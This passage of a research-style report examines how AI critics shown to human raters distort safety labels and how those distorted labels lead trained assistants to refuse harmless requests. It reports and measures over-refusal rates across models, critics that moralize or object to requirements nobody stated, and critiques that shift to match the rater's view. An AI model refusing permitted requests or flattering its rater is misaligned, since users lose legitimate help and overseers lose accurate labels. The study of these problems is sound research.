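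Each rater should stay in one group for the whole session, because a rater who has just read ten stern critiques may judge the next item more strictly even if it has no critique. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 18%, the team needs about 290 independent labels of harmless items in each group. To detect a rise from 5% to 8%, it needs about 1,060 per group. Labeling ten items once each gives more information than labeling one item ten times, so the budget is better spent on more items.

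Some items will have missing data and some raters will be careless, and dropping either can bias the result. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, had a language model classify 200 prompts. It failed on eight, replying with refusals or supportive messages instead of a classification, and all eight were among the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm. If a critic failed in the same way, leaving those items out would make it look better or worse than it is. The team can run the analysis with and without careless raters. Beck and colleagues repeated theirs without the participants who had given the same answer to all ten tables, and their main findings held.

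### A test for each tilt

The test for over-flagging uses plainly harmless items, including some with alarming words. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of asking how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. The team counts how often the critic calls such items harmful and how often raters agree with it.

The same rise in average error on these items can have different causes. If critiques raise the raters' error from 5% to 12%, raters may have become slightly stricter about everything, or the critic may have written very misleading critiques for a few items and good ones for the rest. The team can tell which by comparing the raters' error rate on harmless items that the critic called harmful with their error rate on those it didn't.

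Finding no errors in a small sample is only mildly reassuring. If the critic flags none of 300 harmless items as harmful, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 1%, because the upper 95% confidence limit after zero errors in n trials is roughly 3/n. At that rate, a set with 9,000 harmless items would get about 90 misleading critiques.

To measure the effect of moralizing, the team can compare the original critiques with neutrally worded versions, as with the housewarming lie. It can also add the moral remarks to the neutral versions. If adding a remark such as "people owe their families honesty" changes labels, the remark has an effect apart from the verdict that usually comes with it.

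The team also needs to know how many of the critiques moralize. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI had language models answer yes-or-no questions about an assistant's replies, including whether a reply contained judgmental language. Averaged over all the questions, the largest model was right 94% of the time and the smallest 44%. The team could use a large model to identify judgmental language in critiques, after checking its answers against a few hundred critiques that people have marked.

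To measure sycophancy, the team keeps the item the same and reverses what the critic is told about the rater's view. Suppose the critic argues for "harmful" in 70% of its critiques when told that the rater considers the item harmful, and in 40% when told that the rater considers it fine. The 30-point difference measures the sycophancy. A third set of critiques, written with no information about the rater, shows how much each view shifts the critic. If the rate there is 42%, the critic shifts 28 points toward strict raters and only 2 points toward lenient ones. Because such critiques can make raters disagree more without changing the average label, the team should also compare the spread of the labels.

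### A trial with a deliberately harsh assistant

In *Teacher Biases and AI*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026) registered an experiment close to the design above. They planned to have 3,000 teachers each grade one piece of real student work, a question with handwritten answers. A third would grade it without AI, a third with an ordinary chatbot, and a third with a specially trained assistant. Half of the trained assistants would give fair guidance and half would be systematically harsh.

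Unlike the Greek grading experiment, the trial includes teachers who grade without advice, and its advice comes from a real AI system. The ordinary chatbot is useful for checking whether the tools people already use are harsh, since comparing harsh and fair assistants only shows what harshness can do.

The researchers also planned to vary the student's name at random, to see whether teachers grade identical work differently and whether AI widens or narrows any gap. A labeling project could likewise vary a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the nationality of the person in an account.

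With 500 teachers for each trained assistant, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations between harsh and fair guidance. It is much less sensitive to whether harshness changes the effect of the student's name. Even with only two names, that effect would have to differ by about 0.35 standard deviations between harsh and fair guidance for the same chance of detection.

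A labeling project that copies the trial should add a lenient assistant. The trial didn't have one, so it can't show whether teachers resist lenient advice more than harsh advice. It also had no neutral text, so it can't rule out that talking to any assistant changes grades by making teachers look at the work for longer.

The trial was due to end on July 10, 2026, but no results seem to be public as of October.

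### Why voting doesn't cancel a shared error

Projects often collect several labels for each item and keep the majority label. Suppose 9,000 of a set's 10,000 items are harmless. If each unassisted rater wrongly flags 5% of the harmless items, and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three raters wrongly flags 0.05² × (3 − 2 × 0.05) = 0.725% of them, or about 65 items.

Now suppose critiques raise each rater's error rate to 12%. If the errors are still independent, the majority flags 3.97% of the harmless items, or about 358.

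The same 12% can arise in another way. Suppose the critic writes misleading critiques for a tenth of the harmless items, and 75% of raters who read one flag the item. Raters still flag 5% of the other harmless items. The average is 0.1 × 75% + 0.9 × 5% = 12%. But the majority now flags 84% of the 900 items with misleading critiques (759 items) and about 59 of the other 8,100. That makes 818 wrong labels, more than twice as many as with independent errors.

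Adding raters makes the difference larger.

| Raters per item | No critiques | 12% error, independent | 12% error, from misleading critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| 3 | 65 | 358 | 818 |
| 5 | 10 | 129 | 816 |
| 9 | fewer than 1 | 19 | 856 |

Voting works when raters make different mistakes, so that two careful raters can outvote a third who misread the item. On the 900 items, all the raters have read the same bad argument, and most of them believe it. Adding raters then only gives a better estimate of what people think after reading that critique. If 40% of readers had believed it instead of 75%, a majority of three would have flagged 35% of those items, and a large enough panel would have flagged almost none. Voting therefore reduces a shared error if fewer than half of the raters make it, and increases it if more than half do.

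A team can detect shared errors by counting how often two raters are wrong about the same harmless item. If raters err independently on 12% of the harmless items, any two of them are both wrong about 1.4% of those items, or 130. With the misleading critiques, the average error rate is the same, but any two raters are both wrong about 5.9%, or 527.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* shows the effect of requiring more annotators to agree on a label when they all see the same AI suggestions. The table gives the share of GPT-4's suggested labels that enough of the five annotators chose to meet the agreement threshold.

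| Votes needed | No suggestions shown | Suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Requiring more votes removed many of GPT-4's labels, but it removed a larger share when annotators had worked without suggestions. Suggestions roughly doubled the overlap with GPT-4 at three votes and multiplied it by between 3.5 and almost 5 at five votes.

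### From wrong labels to refusals

Suppose the majority also correctly flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful items in the example. Without critiques, about 7% of the items labeled harmful are harmless. The figure rises to 28% with independent errors and 48% with the misleading critiques.

The pattern of the errors matters as well as their number. A reward model learns what the items with each label have in common. If the errors are random, about 4% of harmless questions of any kind are labeled "harmful", and the reward model can still learn that such questions are usually fine. But if the 900 misleading critiques all concern harmless questions with violent words, 84% of those questions are mislabeled, and the reward model learns to treat violent words as a sign of harm. An assistant trained with it may then start to refuse these harmless questions, a problem called over-refusal.

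Over-flagging often follows recognizable cues, like the word "you" in Yue's test, and the reward model can learn them. If the 900 items had nothing in common, the damage would be closer to that of random errors.

In Lyu and Rahmani's labeling system, one wrong label can reverse what a model learns. Fixed rules turn the labels of a request and its possible answers into a ranking from 0 to 4. The table applies these rules to the question about the Python process.

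| How the request is labeled | An answer that explains how | A refusal | What the model learns to prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign topic | Helpful compliance (4) | Unjustified refusal (1) | The answer |
| Violence, asks for a method | Harmful compliance (0) | Justified refusal (3) | The refusal |

A language model assigns the labels in this system without human raters, but its errors are a good example of tilt. Lyu and Rahmani compared the labels with the most common answer among six human raters. The model matched the raters in 76% of cases on whether a request asked for step-by-step instructions. In all 43 of its errors, it found a request for instructions where the raters saw none. Under the rules, that error can turn a harmless question about a sensitive subject into one that the assistant should refuse.

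Several experiments have changed the training data and measured the effect on the trained model. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) replaced the human labels in a well-known Anthropic collection of human preferences with labels based on five safety rules. Reward models trained on the new labels mostly scored better on a safety test than those trained on the original labels. Because the texts were the same, this is good evidence that labels alone can change a reward model. It doesn't show how an assistant trained with that reward model would behave.

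*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) measured refusals directly, but it changed the harmless examples in the safety training rather than the labels. Models trained with about 22,000 generic harmless examples refused many harmless requests. They refused far fewer when trained with only 248 harmless examples chosen to contain the cues found in harmful requests, such as "inject" and "drop" in database commands.

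This suggests that harmless items with alarming words are the most valuable for preventing over-refusal, because they teach a model that such words alone don't make an item harmful. They are also the items an over-flagging critic is most likely to get wrong, so a few hundred wrong labels could do more damage than their share of the training set suggests.

Human safety labels can cause over-refusal even without an AI critic. Mu and colleagues compared a model trained on such labels with one rewarded partly by a language model applying written rules. On an F1 score from 0 to 100 that combines safety and usefulness, the model trained on human labels scored 91.7, the one with rules scored 97.1, and a model trained only to be helpful scored 95.8. A perfectly safe model would score 91.7 if it were useful only about 85% of the time. The model with rules was about as safe as the one trained on human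 labels but refused far fewer harmless requests.

Mu and colleagues attribute such problems to vague instructions, which leave raters to rely on their own preferences. When ranking replies about self-harm, some raters favored those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which is no help to people in other countries. A critic that praised every mention of a hotline could spread the same preference to all the raters. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of labels, though, because the training also used the rules directly as a reward.

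### How often assistants refuse harmless requests

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six models on prompts from several public collections in August 2026. Two other AI models read each reply, and Jordan counted it as a refusal only if both judged it to be one. The table shows the percentage of prompts that received a refusal written by the model itself. The first five collections contain harmless prompts, many of which resemble harmful ones, and HarmBench contains harmful prompts.

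| Collection | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| PHTest, benign part | 1.5 | 5.7 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| EVOREFUSE | 2.2 | 11.9 | 5.7 | 11.2 | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 6.2 | 32.8 | 9.9 | 25.9 | 19.3 | 7.0 |
| FalseReject | 15.7 | 45.2 | 26.3 | 36.7 | 27.1 | 15.2 |
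| HarmBench | 59.7 | 98.4 | 71.2 | 94.2 | 91.6 | 82.2 |

Older collections such as XSTest are now too easy to show much difference between models, but FalseReject still distinguishes them. Haiku 4.5 refused more harmless prompts than any other model in nearly every collection. It also refused more harmful prompts than the others, as a model with a low threshold for refusing would.

These figures exclude requests that a separate filter blocked before the model could finish answering. For Opus 5, the filter blocked another 17.4% of OR-Bench-Hard, which accounts for nearly three quarters of the harmless prompts that went unanswered there. It also blocked 34.6% of HarmBench, which largely explains why Opus 5 itself refused so few of those prompts. A team measuring how its labels affected an assistant should count refusals and filter blocks separately, because distorted labels in the assistant's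 training can't explain blocks by a filter trained on other data.

The measured refusal rate also depends on how refusals are counted. Jordan found that a search for typical refusal phrases put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate over all the prompts at 32.8%, compared with 20.9% by the two AI judges' count, because the model often opened with such a phrase and then answered. For Opus 5, the search found too few refusals, 7.0% instead of 11.5%. Lyu and Rahmani counted refusals with a similar phrase search when they trained a small open model, Gemma 4 12B, on their labels. The model refused 40.8% of OR-Bench-Hard and 85.0% of a set of toxic prompts, but the first figure isn't comparable with those in the table.

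Developers' own tests can give far lower rates. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 refused 0.08% of harmless requests and Claude Opus 4 refused 0.05%. In July 2026, Anthropic claimed that Opus 5 had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. The trade-off remains, however. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.

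A model that answers almost every everyday question can still refuse most harmless questions on one sensitive subject. In *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests models on biological research, Claude Opus 4.7 refused benign prompts 91.7% of the time, though this figure is rough because it comes from only 12 prompts with five attempts each. If a critic over-flags questions about biology, the team has to look for the damage in that subject, since an average over all subjects could hide it.

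### The missing experiment

No published study seems to follow the whole chain from a tilted critique through human labels to a trained model. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* stops at the labels, and the experiments that changed training data used labels or examples that no critique had influenced. There is evidence for each step, so it is reasonable to infer that a tilted critic causes over-refusal, but nobody has measured the size of the effect.

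Teams that have already trained a reward model can use influence functions as a partial check. These estimate how much each training example changed a model's performance, and *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) reports that they can detect complex biases in human raters. A team could see whether the most damaging labels come mainly from raters who had read a critique. That would suggest the critic is the cause, although without random assignment those raters may have had the harder items.

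A direct test would use two sets of labels for the same items, one from raters who saw critiques and one from raters who didn't. Lyu and Rahmani show how to compare training on two sets of labels. They labeled 443 pairs of answers twice, once with their rules and once with a language model as judge, and the two sets disagreed on 93 pairs. They then trained Gemma on each set, using the same five random starting points. No human raters took part, so the comparison can't show the effect of a critique, but human labels could replace both sets.

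In Lyu and Rahmani's main experiment, the refusal rate on harmless prompts varied between training runs with a standard deviation of only 0.31 percentage points, so five runs for each set of labels would be enough to detect a difference of about half a point. The human labels would be the expensive part. With three raters per item and two sets of labels, the 10,000 items in the example would require 60,000 judgments.

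A third set of labels would take almost no work to make. The team could copy the unassisted labels and wrongly flag another 753 harmless items at random, bringing the total to 818 errors, the same number as with the misleading critiques. If the model trained on the critique-assisted labels refused more harmless requests than one trained on this copy, the cause would be the pattern of the errors, not their number.

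## Ways to keep the critique's help without its tilt

A team can change the critic, what the critic knows about the rater, what the rater sees, and when the rater sees it. Most of these remedies work against only one kind of tilt, and some replace one error with another.

### A critic that can find nothing wrong

The easiest remedy for over-flagging is to let the critic answer "no fault found". Research on code review suggests that this option isn't enough if the rest of the prompt asks for a lot of criticism.

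Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty solution. One prompt asked only whether the code met the requirement. A second also asked for a short explanation, and the third and longest asked for an explanation and corrected code if the answer was no. The models could approve the code under all three prompts. The table shows how often they rejected correct solutions in one of the three collections of tasks.

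| Model | Yes or no only | With explanation | With explanation and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 59% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 34% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% | 23% | 34% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36% | 31% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 87% | 84% |

The longest prompt also made most models accept fewer faulty solutions, but additional rejections of correct solutions often outweighed this gain. In another collection, it made GPT-4o reject nearly all of 19 faulty solutions it would otherwise have accepted, but also 267 more correct ones. In 14% of the false rejections with explanations, the model mainly objected that the code broke a requirement nobody had stated, much as a moralizing critic invents duties.

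These models are no longer current, and results from code may not apply to judging conduct. Still, a team could reduce the pressure to find fault by first asking the critic for only a verdict, then requesting a critique in a separate call only if the verdict identifies a problem.

Jin and Chen also propose testing each claimed fault by running the original code and the model's correction through the same tests. A labeling project could similarly ask the critic for the smallest change that would make a message harmless, then have people who haven't read the critique label both versions. If they give both the same label, the supposed fault probably made little difference. This takes extra ratings, so it suits a sample of critiques better than all of them.

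The critic should also quote a passage for each harm it claims and state how likely the harm is. Quotations make invented facts easy to spot, but they wouldn't have stopped the critique of the houseplant question, because that critique described the message accurately. An honest estimate that one in 1,000 such users wants to poison a cat would have helped more. But the critic may guess the number and raters may trust it, so the team should check the estimates against a panel's labels, at least for harms that a panel can judge.

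Training can reward the critic for clearing harmless items as well as for finding faults. If *a* is the share of harmless items it clears and *b* the share of harmful items it flags, one suitable score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

*Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) evaluates a model's critiques of its own answers with a form of F1 that gives 0 to a critic that flags everything. Before the researchers rewarded the critiques, the model called only 4% of its answers incorrect, when 27% were. With the reward, it called 21% incorrect, when 29% were, and its F1 rose from 34.3% to 56.1%. That critic was too lenient at first, so the experiment doesn't show that the same reward would fix one that flags too much. This approach also needs items with trustworthy labels, which are scarce for moral questions.

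A critic adjusted to raise fewer false alarms may start to miss serious harm. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes how the education company MagicSchool adjusted 21 AI evaluators that had raised too many false alarms. It recommends testing each softened prompt on ordinary items and on severe cases that must always fail. For a harm critic, the severe cases could be explicit threats, and the team would reject any new version that marked one as harmless.

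### Telling the critic not to agree

A developer worried about sycophancy will probably start by telling the critic to avoid it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested two such prompts. A gentle one asked the model to consider whether the user was right before agreeing, and a firm one told it to put truth before approval and to say clearly when the user was wrong.

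They also tested activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it runs. They measured how those signals differed between factual questions with and without a user's wrong suggestion. They then shifted the signals along that difference, choosing the direction and strength that best kept the model's answers correct.

The table shows, in percent, how positive two small models from 2024 were about arguments, poems and mathematical answers. As a control, the researchers also set 1,000 randomly chosen weights in each model to zero.

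| Change to the model | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4 | 42.2 |
| Gentle prompt | 25.3 | 29.1 |
| Firm prompt | 34.9 | 21.4 |
| Steering | 45.7 | 49.8 |
| Random weights set to zero | 54.5 | 45.9 |

Both prompts made the feedback 13 to 24 points less positive. Steering lowered positivity slightly in one model and raised it in the other, but these changes are hard to tell from noise, since even the random control moved the averages by 4 or 5 points. Judging from the percentages, the test used only 22 arguments, 28 poems and 74 mathematical answers.

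The researchers didn't measure whether the feedback was right, so less positive feedback wasn't necessarily more accurate. A model that condemned every poem would get the best possible score on this test. The same prompts could shift a harm critic from sycophancy to over-flagging.

Both the gentle prompt and steering made Llama less accurate on some other tasks, which is a reason for caution. With the gentle prompt, its score on a broad test of academic knowledge fell from 57.0% to 35.9%. On general-knowledge questions, its score fell from 62.4% to 37.2% with that prompt and to 21.6% with steering. Scores on a harder academic test hardly changed.

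The results on moral judgments were mixed too. Without the prompts or steering, Llama reversed 33% of its verdicts on forum conflicts under pressure from the user. The prompts cut this to 18% and 14%, but steering doubled it to 66%. In Qwen, the gentle prompt lowered the rate from 54% to 48%, while the firm prompt and steering raised it to 61% and 62%. Steering derived from factual questions therefore seems a poor choice for a moral critic.

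A critic that resists the rater may also resist good corrections. In tests on factual questions, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the figures were 27% and 98%. On half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct. The anti-sycophancy prompts reduced both kinds of updating. A critic with such a prompt might ignore a rater who points out that the flatmate's phone was off.

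### Hiding the rater's opinion

To keep the critic from fitting its critique to the rater's opinion, the team can withhold the rater's name, profile, earlier labels, draft label and written reasons, so the critic works only from the item and the policy. This addresses sycophancy directly but does nothing about over-flagging or moralizing.

Removing only the rater's name is not enough. Shapira and colleagues found that models also followed wrong answers from other people, and followed apparent experts more often than the user. Telling the models that only an independent grader would see their answer made little difference. A tool that passes on a draft label as "the senior reviewer's view" could make the problem worse.

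Opinions can also reach the critic by accident. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes how an earlier score can stay in a model's input as a tag on a revised text or as a label from a previous stage. A rater who chats with the critic can also reveal an opinion just by asking a question. Writing the critiques before the rater starts work keeps the rater's opinion from influencing them.

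A critic that isn't shown the rater's opinion can't respond to what that rater has missed. One compromise is to ask the critic about a factual claim without passing that opinion on. After writing its critique, the critic could receive the question "Does the account say that the flatmate's phone was off?" but not the rater's score of 2 for the conduct.

### Evidence without a verdict

Raters can agree with an AI's verdict without checking anything. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested which parts of an AI assistant's output helped raters with fact-checking. They compared ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked without the assistant, eight saw different parts of its output, and one saw two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts.

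On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, raters were most accurate overall (73.3%) when they saw only search results with selected quotations. When the AI's verdict was right, these raters reached 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When it was wrong, they reached 64.0%, compared with 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Showing only the evidence avoided the harm that the full output caused when the AI was wrong. The interface warned raters in several places that the output could mislead them, but many evidently followed the output anyway.

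Dividing the work between people and the AI gave the best results. The AI alone was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences. When people decided the 280 uncertain sentences by majority vote and the AI decided the rest, accuracy was 89.3%. It rose to 91.3% when the people also saw the evidence.

In a later round, when the pool of raters had more practice, showing them evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and showing the full output with verdict and confidence reduced it. A team therefore needs to retest its critiques as its raters improve.

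For harm labels, the evidence could be quoted passages and the relevant policy rule, without a verdict of "harmful" or "harmless". This should reduce over-flagging and moralizing, because it removes the critic's conclusion and its reproach. But the critic still chooses the passages, and it could quote only the alarming ones. The gain may also be smaller than in fact-checking, where web pages gave raters new information. A quotation from a three-sentence message only repeats what raters have just read.

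### Two-sided critiques and debate

A debate extends the two-sided critique by having two models argue opposing sides and respond to each other. Either format should reduce a one-sided push toward severity or leniency.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19. Half of the 68 participants held mainstream scientific views on the disease and half held skeptical ones. In each session, a participant judged a claim before and after three rounds with either two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides or one copy defending an assigned side, which was false about half the time. Each version had 448 sessions, and participants could question the models in both.

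| Participants | Debate: correct before → after | One adviser: correct before → after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Participants with mainstream views switched from a correct first judgment to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with one adviser. For skeptics, the advantage of debate was not statistically significant.

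This comparison favors debate because the adviser was wrong half the time, and a critic that unreliable would be useless. In the published figures, participants were right in about 84% of sessions when the adviser defended the truth and 37% when it defended a falsehood. If they had responded the same way to a more reliable adviser, participants would have matched debate's accuracy with one that was right 70% of the time and reached about 79% with one that was right 90% of the time. Debate is therefore most useful when the team can't trust its critic.

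*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) tested debate with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. Participants judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words and didn't know what the participant believed. The researchers swapped the order of the arguments so that neither side always came first.

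Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with one adviser. But the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so any prompt to reconsider might have produced some of its gain. Judging from the percentages, the groups had about 90 and 80 people, too few to rule out chance as the cause of the final 9-point gap.

When Jain and colleagues showed raters two opposing AI outputs, the raters did about as well as they did without help, whether the AI's own verdict was right or wrong. The researchers note that they hadn't trained the model to argue both sides, and that raters had twice as much text to read as in the next-longest version and may have ignored it.

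Debate is also slow. A session in the COVID-19 experiment took about 11 minutes, so collecting three labels for each of 10,000 items would take about 5,500 hours. These experiments all used questions with factual answers. On the more contested question of hate speech, average ratings were almost the same with GPT-3's short two-sided explanations as with no explanation.

### When balance misleads

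Arguing both sides can make a clear case look debatable. For example, a rater might see the message "I know which bus your daughter takes. Withdraw the complaint or she won't get home." A critic required to defend it might suggest that the writer is warning about an unreliable bus. A rater who would have labeled the threat harmful at once now has a reason to hesitate, and that reason gets as much space in the layout as the threat.

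This objection is right about clear cases. Most raters will probably see through such a feeble argument, but small losses on clear items add up because there are so many of them. Suppose that 80% of items are clear and that raters mislabel 5% of those and 40% of the borderline items. If two-sided critiques raise the error rate on clear items to 8% and lower it on borderline items to 30%, the overall error rate rises from 12% to 12.4%, even though the critiques helped a lot on borderline items. If the team shows the critiques only for borderline items, the overall rate falls to 10%.

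The team could use two-sided critiques only for items on which unassisted raters disagree. This is safer than letting the critic leave one side empty when there is no real case to make, because an over-flagging critic would leave the "harmless" side empty too often and its tilt would return. Raters can all overlook the same threat, though, so the team still needs some way to question their unanimous labels.

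### Labeling before and after the critique

The rater can also label the item before reading the critique, then give a second label with a reason after reading it. This preserves the rater's own judgment and shows what the critique changed, but it doesn't remove any tilt from the critique.

In the COVID-19 experiment, accuracy fell by only 1.4 points with one adviser, from 61.4% to 60.0%, but the published breakdown implies that about 85 correct judgments became wrong and about 79 wrong ones became correct. Without the first judgments, the adviser would have seemed to have almost no effect. A labeling team would not know the correct label for most items, but it could still see whether its critic moved far more labels toward "harmful" than toward "harmless".

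If the team discovers after six months that the critic was moralizing, it can also return to the first labels, which raters gave before seeing each critique, without paying for new ones. Critiques of earlier items may still have influenced these labels. A small group of raters who never see critiques would help detect that influence.

The label a rater gives before seeing a critique can influence the one they give afterward. Jain and colleagues cite research in which asking people to decide before seeing AI advice made them rely on it less. Deciding first protects raters from bad critiques, but may also make them defend a mistake that a good critique has just exposed. Raters may also read less carefully the first time if they know they will see a critique.

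To test whether the first label anchors raters, the team can have another random group read the critique before labeling. If that group follows both good and bad critiques more often, committing to a first label makes raters more stubborn in general. The result may depend on who the raters are. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* notes that crowdworkers may be especially easy to sway and that specialists might anchor less on AI suggestions.

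The form should ask for a short reason whether or not the rater changes the label. If only changes require a reason, keeping the first label takes less work, just as accepting a value took less work than correcting it in the emissions experiment. A useful reason refers to something in the item, such as "I missed the threat in the last line". If a rater writes only "the critique convinced me", the team can send the item to someone else.

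### Different critiques for different raters

When all the raters of an item read the same misleading critique, voting can turn their shared mistake into the final label. Showing them critiques from different critics reduces this risk, but only to the extent that the critics make different mistakes.

The table uses the earlier example of 9,000 harmless items, a tenth of which have misleading critiques, and shows the result of a majority vote among three raters under different arrangements.

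| What the three raters read | Harmless items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| No critiques | 65 |
| The same critique | 818 |
| Critiques from three critics that share half their mistakes and otherwise err independently | 562 |
| Critiques from three critics that err independently | 358 |
| A critique for one rater, none for the other two | 125 |

Real critics probably share many mistakes, because developers train them on similar data. Prompting the same model in three ways may add even less variety. Of the arrangements in the table that use critiques, showing a critique to only one rater works best.

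That arrangement also gives up some of the help. Suppose an unassisted rater catches 70% of harmful items, an assisted one catches 88%, and raters miss items independently. A majority vote of three raters catches 78% when nobody reads a critique, 86% when one rater does, and 96% when all three do. The best arrangement depends on how much worse a missed harm is than a false alarm.

Raters should also vote without discussing the item first. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, some participants judged a debate alone and then discussed it in small groups, and their accuracy hardly changed, going from 63.0% to 62.2%. The researchers also calculated majority votes from the separate judgments of these and other participants. Those votes were right 62.5% of the time after the debates, up from 43.1% before them. Voting therefore did about as well as discussion and took no extra time from the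 raters.

### One labeling task from start to finish

Suppose a team has to label 10,000 messages to an AI assistant, of which 1,000 are harmful. Under the team's policy, asking for a private person's address is harmful if there are signs that the user wants to threaten, stalk or hurt that person. One message reads: "My ex moved out and took our dog. How do I find her new address?"

Three raters first label each message alone. If each wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages and misses 30% of harmful ones, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 1,913 messages and all label 27 harmful messages "harmless". Two raters label the message about the dog "harmless" and one labels it "harmful".

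The critic reads every message and the policy but sees no labels. Raters see its critique only when they disagreed or when it reports a harm that none of the three raters flagged. If the critic wrongly flags 10% of the messages that raters correctly agreed were harmless, and catches 90% of the 27 harmful messages they all missed, it will send another 796 unanimously labeled messages back to raters, of which only 24 will be harmful. The team may decide that finding one harmful message for every 33 it reviews is worth the effort only for grave harms, such as threats to life.

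For the second round, the team randomly decides what each of the three raters sees.

| Rater | What the rater sees with the message about the dog |
|---|---|
| A | The passage "find her new address" and the policy rule, with no verdict |
| B | A two-sided critique from a different model. Harmful: the user wants to locate a former partner who may not want contact. Harmless: the user gives an ordinary reason and makes no threat. |
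| C | The message again, with no critique |

All three raters give a second label and a short reason, and the majority second label becomes final. Suppose rater A, the only one who chose "harmful", switches to "harmless" because the rule requires signs of bad intent and the message contains none. The team can check that reason against the message. If A had written that decent people leave their former partners alone, the team would send the item to another rater, since that duty isn't in the policy.

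If the team reviews every label that the critic questions, the second round covers about 2,700 messages and adds about 8,100 labels to the original 30,000. Raters sometimes change their minds just because they look again, so the team should keep comparing the changes made by A and B with those made by C. If raters in A's position move toward "harmful" much more often than those in C's, and a careful panel finds that the extra changes are mostly mistakes, the team can stop showing that kind of critique and use the first labels for the affected messages.
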